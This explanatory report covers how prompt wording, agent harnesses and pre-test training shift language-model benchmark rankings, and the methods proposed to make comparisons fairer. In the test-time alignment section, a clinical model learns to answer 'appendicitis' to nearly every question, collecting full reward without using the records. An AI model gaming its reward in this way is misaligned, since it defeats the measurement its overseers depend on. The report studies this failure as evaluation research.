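An evaluator could avoid the search by using the prompt or harness that each developer recommends. Developers know which formats they used in training, so their recommendations should often work well. This is a sensible way to compare products, since many customers will follow the same advice. It is less suitable for comparing models, because the results also depend on each developer's skill at writing prompts and how much effort it spent on the benchmark. A native harness is also not always the best choice, as GPT's results in Codex showed.

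Developers who choose their own prompts can also gain places on a leaderboard. The main benchmark for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings, lets developers specify their own prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six small embedding models with about 40 plausible prompts on each of 11 datasets. The model bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Someone who set the prompts for all six models could put any of them first by giving it its best prompts and the others their worst.

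The second case is an upper bound, because nobody controls all the prompts on a public leaderboard, but it could happen in a company's own report. A developer may also distort a comparison without bad intentions, by reporting the score from the prompt that worked best during development. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be above the median over the 40 prompts.

Some evaluation libraries already tailor prompts to particular models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's simple-evals library sends the system message "You are a helpful assistant" to models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a much longer one to Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none to reasoning models. These may all be good choices, but two scores from this library can come from different prompts even though the question template is the same, and OpenAI chose the prompt for Claude, a competitor's model.

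### When prompting is enough

In spite of these problems, better prompts do sometimes fix an unfair comparison, and the fix can be very simple. On MedCalc-Bench, models calculate clinical values from patient notes. With HELM's standard prompt, which doesn't ask for reasoning, the reasoning model o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points in Aali and colleagues' tests. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude gained 14.3 points, o3 Mini hardly changed, and the two models were practically tied:

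| Accuracy (%) | Standard prompt | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini | 34.0 | 34.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0 | 35.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B | 44.9 | 66.2 |

The standard prompt had in effect compared a model that worked through the calculation with one that mostly answered straight away. On MMLU-Pro, the same request reduced Llama's lead over the much smaller Qwen3 4B from 19.8 points to 2.3. A better shared prompt was enough, without tuning one for each model, because it helped the models that needed it and did little harm to the others.

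Optimising prompts beyond step-by-step reasoning added almost nothing on average. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with the standard prompt, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with the optimised prompts. This is some evidence that most models had come close to what prompting could achieve, though individual models could still gain, as GPT-4o did with GEPA. Fairer prompting also doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between two models. On GPQA, o3 Mini led Claude by 0.6 points with the standard prompt and by 4.3 when each model used its best prompt. Aali and colleagues chose the best prompts by their scores on the test questions, so selection error may explain part of the change.

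Better prompting is most likely to put models on an equal footing when they follow instructions well and the scorer accepts any clear form of the right answer. In the chess test, Muse Spark gave an illegal move 9.0% of the time, even though the prompt listed the legal ones. Lesort and colleagues suggest that bad formatting causes some illegal moves and that better formatting instructions could raise some models' scores. A more forgiving parser might recover the same points without a search for better prompts.

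Hua and colleagues' judge model made rankings much steadier, but a judge also needs a prompt. Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini assess open-ended replies from four models of similar ability, using 100 different judging prompts. The models' ranking changed under 36% of the prompts. Hua and colleagues' results are probably less sensitive to the judging prompt, because their judge had the easier task of comparing replies with a correct answer.

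The last condition is that a good prompt exists for every model and that the evaluator can find it. Evaluators can't confirm this just because their search has stopped finding improvements, since it may have missed better prompts. Sometimes no ordinary prompt works. Kim and colleagues' household agents from the plain harness kept writing invalid tool calls, although the prompt described the required form. If training has tied a skill that closely to one format, clearer instructions are unlikely to help much, but an evaluator can let the agent use that format or train it on the new one.

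### What to report

Since no single prompt or average serves every purpose, evaluators should publish the score of every model in every format they tested. Readers can then take the column that resembles their own use, or calculate whichever average or maximum they need. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, did this for three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness has no retries or checks. The improved one compresses the context and retries failed tool calls, and the full one also checks the agent's work and can return to an earlier state. The scores are averages of two runs:

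| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |

Each harness has a different winner. GPT-5.4 has the highest average and GLM-5.1 the highest maximum, so these real scores follow much the same pattern as the invented ones. Comparing each pair of models across each pair of harnesses gives nine comparisons, and the models' order reverses in six of them. But no winner leads the runner-up by more than 2.5 points, and chance could easily produce leads of that size on 100 tasks.

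Zhang and colleagues emphasise that, in the same table, the variance between harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. They conclude that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are about equally capable. This is useful to someone building an agent, since moving from the minimal to the full harness added 8.5 to 13 points. It is much less useful for judging whether rankings are reliable, because about 88% of the table's variance comes from the harnesses' general effect, which cancels when models share a harness. The models account for about 3% and the interaction between model and harness for about 9%. The typical interaction is about 1.3 points, little more than one task out of 100, so it could all be noise.

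A report on rank stability should include how often models swap places when the format changes and how often they swap when the evaluator repeats a test unchanged. If the two rates are about the same, the format may have no effect on the ranking. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the number of reversals along with the size of the interaction between model and format. They also suggest a confidence interval for that size, because estimates from small tables tend to be too high.

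For agents, they also propose a "harness card" that would accompany every score. It would list:

- where the agent runs, and its limits on steps and time
- its tools, their descriptions and error messages
- how the harness builds and shortens the context
- the rules for retrying and stopping
- what the harness records
- how it checks the agent's work
- what the agent may do without a person's approval

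A card like this would have revealed PI's missing time limit, but it would not show whether a developer had tried 20 harnesses and published the best. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop people from choosing a harness because it favours their model. Evaluators should therefore also report how many prompts or harnesses they tried for each model and which tasks they used to choose between them.

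The card should also name the service that ran the model. Epoch AI ran open models through various companies' services and found that some cut replies short or had lower length limits than they advertised. In one setup, the service running gpt-oss never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Anyone comparing those scores could have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help the model.

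Testing every model in many formats is expensive, but evaluators can estimate most of the results. Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, runs each model on only a small share of the possible pairs of prompt and question, and spreads these tests evenly over both. It then fits a statistical model from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that the language model answers question j correctly with prompt i is

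P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

Here θᵢ measures how well prompt i works for that model, and βⱼ measures how difficult question j is. PromptEval estimates these values from the answers it has and uses them to predict the rest. Combining the real and predicted answers gives an estimated score for each prompt, and so a distribution of scores over the pool. Testing 100 prompts on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would take about 1.4 million answers. PromptEval gave accurate estimates from about 28,000 answers, the equivalent of two ordinary runs.

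Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 5th percentile as what a user with no experience of prompting might get, and the 95th percentile as what an expert could achieve. These percentiles describe only the prompts that the evaluator supplied. If those are 100 rewordings of a question with lettered options, the 95th percentile doesn't measure what an expert could achieve with a completely different format.

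PromptEval also estimates a model's highest and lowest scores across prompts less accurately than its middle ones, so it suits questions about typical performance better than questions about the best a model can do. The simple formula assumes that a better prompt helps on every question. A prompt that helps with calculations but hurts on questions about facts would break that assumption, although the answers PromptEval has collected correct some of the error. Evaluators could use PromptEval to find the formats in which two models score closely or their ranking changes, then test both models on every question in those formats.

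## Can identical training before the test do what prompting cannot?

Training every model on the task before a test can make up for practice that some of them missed, even when no prompt would. In an experiment with 61 models, this training halved the disagreement between the models' rankings on different benchmarks. But the evaluator still has to choose a format for the training, and that choice can limit how well a model does. Evaluators also can't retrain some commercial models, so it is up to developers to train those models on varied formats. In the tests so far, training on varied formats worked best when agents met new combinations of familiar harness parts.

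### Fine-tuning before every benchmark

Train-before-test means giving every model under comparison the same task-related training before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it to adjust the scores of 56 base models for unequal practice. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) asked whether it also makes different benchmarks rank models similarly.

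Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each of 61 open models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Each model trained for five passes on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's own training questions. The researchers repeated this at three learning rates, kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, and tested it without worked examples. This left 1,464 fine-tuned models.

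They compared the rankings from every pair of benchmarks using Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, two benchmarks rank a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all model pairs in the same order.

| Agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | Without training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K and MathQA | 0.55 | 0.84 |

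The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. Two typical benchmarks ranked roughly 440 of these pairs differently before training and about 220 afterwards. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, but GSM8K requires a written answer and MathQA a choice between options, so differences in how much practice the models had with each format could explain much of the earlier disagreement between the two benchmarks.

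The new rankings could agree with each other and still be wrong, because fine-tuning might make every benchmark measure the same irrelevant thing, such as how readily a model responds to fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring the models' perplexity, or how poorly they predict ordinary text, on text from 2025 that none of them could have seen. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning was a good predictor of benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78, so the rankings seem to reflect something the models already had. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, but instruction tuning tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text while raising their benchmark scores.

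The result is weaker evidence about models of similar ability. The largest model has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and any reasonable test should rank most models across such a range correctly. After training, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rose with pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models, so the averages describe benchmarks on which this kind of training works.

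Zhang and colleagues say that train-before-test measures a model's potential and recommend using it alongside ordinary testing. Train-before-test suits teams that will fine-tune whichever model they choose.

### Learning from the test questions without their answers

Suitable training data is often hard to find. AIME has no official training set, and MMLU's consists largely of reading comprehension, although the test covers general knowledge. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* shows that the choice of data matters for reasoning tasks. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from one of four collections of reasoning data, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. The experiment used only one model, so it doesn't show that rankings would change. But if a collection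 suits one model better than another, the evaluator's choice of data could determine which model scores higher.

The paper's alternative, test-time alignment, needs only one question with a known answer. It trains the model by reinforcement learning with GRPO, in two stages. In the first, the model attempts that question many times and receives a reward for correct answers. In the second, it trains on the benchmark's own questions without seeing their answers. It generates 32 replies to each question, and the most common answer serves as a temporary label. Replies that give this answer receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0.

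Suppose that 18 of 32 replies to a question give the answer 16, nine give 8, and five contain no answer that the program can read. The mean reward is 18/32 = 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so the 18 replies get an advantage of about +0.88 and the other 14 about −1.13. Replies without a readable answer never count toward the majority, so training also teaches the model to follow the required format.

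If most of the answers had been 8, the same procedure would have reinforced the wrong answer. It can therefore do little to teach a model an answer it rarely finds, but it can turn an answer that the model gives in 56% of its attempts into one it gives almost every time. Test-time alignment can raise a score by making a model more consistent, even if the original format caused no problems. This may partly explain why base models nearly caught up with versions with extra training in mathematics.

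The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 before alignment to 0.91 after it. Rankings on GSM8K and a close variant of it agreed both before and after. On MATH500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model had a published score of 0.6%, and a version trained by reinforcement learning had 50.0%. After alignment, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The two unaligned scores come from earlier work under other conditions, so the exact change in the gap is uncertain. Still, the base model probably had much of the skill already, since it reached 40.5% with one labelled example.

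The scores were also stable. Choosing a different labelled example changed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 by less than a point. The 16-point range from supervised training isn't quite a fair comparison, because swapping a whole dataset is a much larger change than swapping one example.

Training models on the test questions could be unfair even without the answers, because the models might adapt to those particular questions. To check, the researchers trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Scores on the two were almost the same, so the models had not just adapted to the questions they had trained on.

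The labelled question was essential on a clinical benchmark, where a model diagnoses patients from their records. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its replies, and its accuracy was 25.0%. Every reply earns the full reward when all the replies agree, so the model could maximise its reward without using the records.

Majority voting also doesn't suit programming, because agreement between replies is a poor guide to whether code is correct. The method's developers have not yet extended it to agents, where differences in format matter most.

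### Ten vectors in front of the question

A much lighter form of training leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts only a soft prompt, using the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning. A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a few extra vectors placed in front of the question's vectors. These extra vectors need not correspond to any words.

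Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven models and seven datasets in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*. They trained ten vectors for about 80 steps, or roughly 640 examples, which took about a minute and a half. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, as is common in models with 7 billion parameters, that makes 40,960 trainable numbers, about 0.0006% of the model's size.

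They wanted to teach models the answer format without teaching them the subject, so they measured the two separately. In a blog post of the same title, Erkan explains how:

| | Questions with fixed options | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The correct option is the one the model finds most probable | A judge model finds the correct answer anywhere in the reply |
| Format-following | The reply exactly matches one of the options | The judge finds that the reply has the required form |

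During training, format-following rose to 90–100% while knowledge stayed flat. Models learned the format of fixed-option questions after about 40 steps and open-ended formats, such as putting the final answer after a row of hash signs, after about 80.

The knowledge measure for open-ended questions is lenient, which makes the flat line harder to interpret. In one of Erkan's examples, a base model correctly works out that a child has 16 seashells, then repeats the question and answers 8. A judge that accepts the right answer anywhere in the reply would count this as knowledge. If training led the model to give one correct answer instead of several conflicting ones, its real performance would improve, but this measure could stay the same.

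Erkan and colleagues compared soft prompts with ordinary prompts with zero or three worked examples. Soft prompts brought base models closest to the scores of their post-trained versions. When answers had to match the reference exactly, base models given ordinary prompts scored close to zero on most tasks, even with examples. Soft prompts also helped some post-trained models.

A developer can use this to choose between base models without paying to post-train each one. Erkan and colleagues report that base models' scores with soft prompts predicted the ranking of the post-trained models better than their scores with ordinary prompts did. But many of the ordinary scores were so close to zero that the sorting program listed tied models in alphabetical order, which made the rankings used for comparison partly meaningless. Ordinary prompts scored with a lenient parser would have been a stronger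 baseline. Some of the researchers work at Aleph Alpha, a company that develops language models and would benefit from a cheap way to compare them, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Chess in one message or many

All three methods train the model in a format that the evaluator has chosen. An experiment with GPT-3.5 in the winter of 2023–24 showed that this choice can still matter after fine-tuning. The task was to continue a game of chess. In one format, the model received all the moves so far in a single message:

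```
1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4
```

In the other, the same game was written as a conversation, with the opponent's moves as user messages and the model's as assistant messages. Nothing about the position was hidden or encoded. A human player would get used to either format in a moment.

The researchers measured how often the model made illegal moves and used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to calculate how much worse each legal move was than the best one. They first varied the instructions while keeping the game in a single message. Small changes, such as adding examples of valid output, had large effects on the rate of illegal moves. Among the prompts that almost always produced something recognisable as a move, the rate ranged from about 5% to just over 25%.

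They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3.5 on each prompt, using the same games. Training largely removed the differences caused by the wording of the instructions, and the copies that saw the game in one message began to choose the same moves. But the copies that saw it as a conversation still made illegal moves more often. Their legal moves were also worse, though this difference was less clear.

Even the best fine-tuned copy did worse than a related model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text rather than using a chat format. Given an ordinary game record with a tournament header, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct made illegal moves only 0.1–0.25% of the time, without any fine-tuning. GPT-3.5's pretraining data probably included huge numbers of games in that notation. The chat format, or the training that came with it, may have made that skill harder to elicit.

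A model's score after training in one format is therefore not an upper limit on what it can do in another. Suppose two models play chess equally well, but one learned from game records and the other from move-by-move conversations. If the evaluator fine-tunes both on game records, the first could score higher even though both received the same fine-tuning. To avoid this, the evaluator could train each model in several formats and compare their best results on held-out questions, but each extra format requires another full round of training.

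The experiment may exaggerate the problem. It used one old model and one game, and GPT-3.5's exposure to standard chess notation was probably unusual. More training might have closed the gap. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also update only a small number of added weights, which could limit what the model learned. Customers can't see or change which weights the service updates.

### How much training is enough?

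Too little training leaves some models short of practice, and too much may teach them the skill that the test is supposed to measure. The methods make very different choices:

| Method | What the training changes | Questions with answers | Reported training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised train-before-test | Model weights or a small set of added ones | Up to hundreds of thousands | 10 hours (0.6-billion-parameter model, GSM8K) |
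| Test-time alignment | Model weights | 1 | 1 hour 47 minutes (same model and test) |
| Soft prompt | Ten input vectors | About 640 | 1.5 minutes (7-billion-parameter model) |

Including the test itself, supervised training took 32 times as long as an ordinary evaluation of the same model, and test-time alignment took 6.6 times as long. Zhang and colleagues argue that train-before-test can make up for some of the extra time, because evaluators need fewer benchmarks if the rankings agree. This helps only evaluators who want an overall ranking, not those who need a test for a particular application.

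Soft prompts are the least likely to teach a model new mathematics, since the weights stay fixed and the vectors can hold little information. But for the same reason, they may not make up for a lack of practice. Older models needed tens of thousands of training questions to catch up on MMLU, and a soft prompt that teaches a model to write "B" in the right place may not teach it to compare four options. Supervised training can teach both skills, but it could also teach the subject being tested. An evaluator could test for this by checking whether rankings keep changing as training increases.

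All of these methods require access to the model that some providers don't give. Soft prompts require the evaluator to insert vectors directly into the model, which a service that accepts only text doesn't allow. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers don't make fine-tuning easy, and argue that the providers are at fault. But until that changes, evaluators can't use train-before-test for some of the comparisons that interest customers most.

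### Training on several wordings at once

Developers have access to a model's training, which evaluators lack. They could make models less dependent on prompt format before testing by presenting each training task in many formats.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, tested several ways to do this. Sadrieh trained two Llama and two Qwen base models on 48 datasets, with several human-written templates for each, and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. The thesis asks first whether some templates are simply better than others, or whether the best template varies from question to question. It measures this with

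interaction fraction = 1 − (global span / local span)

The global span is the average score of a dataset's best template minus that of its worst. The local span is the gap between the best and worst template on each question, averaged over the questions. Suppose a dataset has two questions, and a model answers only the first correctly with one template and only the second with another. Both templates score 50%, so the global span is zero. But the gap between them is 1 on each question, so the local span and the interaction fraction are both 1.

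The fraction averaged 54% across the models and datasets, so more than half of the variation on individual questions doesn't show up in the templates' average scores. This interaction is between a template and a question within one model, so it doesn't directly affect which model ranks higher, but it does mean that replacing a bad template with a good one can't make a model consistent. Some of the variation may also come from guessing.

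Sadrieh next looked at why training on several templates doesn't remove the variation. Each template produces its own gradient, and in Llama-3.2-1B these gradients mostly pointed in similar directions. But for 57% of the weights, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. That is less disagreement than chance would produce, since with three templates and random signs the figure would be 75%.

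Ordinary training averages the templates' gradients, but the thesis proposes resolving conflicts between them first. If three templates would change a weight by +3, +2 and −4, the ordinary average is +0.33. Prompt-TIES, one of two new methods in the thesis, adds the three values and, because the total is positive, averages only the positive ones, which gives +2.5. Before this step, it discards the smallest 20% of each template's changes.

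The new methods nearly halved the variance between templates on individual questions in the two smaller models, with little loss of accuracy. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only 29%, so these models still depended considerably on wording. Simply mixing templates in the training data gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably make answers more consistent. The benefit was clearest in the models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. Sadrieh updated every weight in those models but trained only a small set of added weights in the two 8-billion-parameter models.

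### Training agents in many harnesses

Developers of coding agents have begun to vary the harness in the same way. For KAT-Coder-V2.5, the KwaiKAT team rewrote tool names, arguments, output formats and prompts during training without changing what the tools did. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the same task can appear in many harnesses because the reward depends on whether the finished code passes its tests. The team also added realistic faults, such as failed commands and truncated output, so that the model would learn to keep working despite them.

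KAT-Coder-V2.5 came second to Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of software issues, but the team ran this comparison in a single harness, Claude Code. The ranking shows that the model works well in Claude Code, but it doesn't measure how much the varied training reduced the model's dependence on a particular harness.

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured that reduction directly. They divided a harness into five parts: the system prompt, tools, feedback format, context handling and workflow. They made three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵ = 243 harnesses. For example, the tools could have their normal names, related names or meaningless ones, and the last two versions also included decoy tools that did nothing.

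Training in all 243 harnesses would spread a fixed budget thinly, so Bai and colleagues chose 18. For any two parts, each of the 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of versions appears in exactly two of the 18. Nine harnesses would let each combination appear once, but a design with five parts and three versions of each needs at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11, so 18 is the smallest balanced size.

They trained one copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B in a single base harness and another in the 18, for the same number of steps. These are the results on a benchmark of general office and file tasks:

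| Success rate (%) | Base harness | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the base harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Trained in 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The copy trained in one harness lost 11.7 points on the unseen combinations, while the copy trained in varied harnesses lost only 1.0. Varied training therefore removed about 90% of the loss, with almost no drop in score in the base harness. But that training had included every part of the test harnesses, and only the combinations were new.

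Claude Code is a harder test because none of its parts came from the set of 243. The gap between the base harness and Claude Code shrank from 13.8 points to 10.0. Some of the remaining gap may be unrelated to training, since Claude Code may suit these tasks less well. On PinchBench, another set of everyday agent tasks, the untrained model scored 51.5% in Claude Code. It scored 50.3% after training in the base harness and 59.8% after training in 18 harnesses.

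A few harnesses seem to provide most of the benefit. For a model with 4 billion parameters, training in three harnesses instead of one raised the success rate on unseen combinations by 11.4 points, and training in 18 added another 4.0 points. Training in all 243 with the same budget worked less well than training in the selected 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses.

These gains are much larger than the changes of less than a point that Le and colleagues found when they trained a coding model in four harnesses. Le and colleagues replayed a fixed collection of attempts at 183 tasks, whereas Bai and colleagues used 13,500 tasks and let their models generate new attempts as they improved. The tasks and models also differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

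Bai and colleagues did not test whether varied training makes rankings more stable. If every developer trains this way, a shared harness should come closer to treating all models alike. If only some do, their models will have an advantage in any harness that is unfamiliar to all the models. A customer who builds a custom harness benefits from that advantage, but one who uses each model in its developer's own product may not benefit at all.
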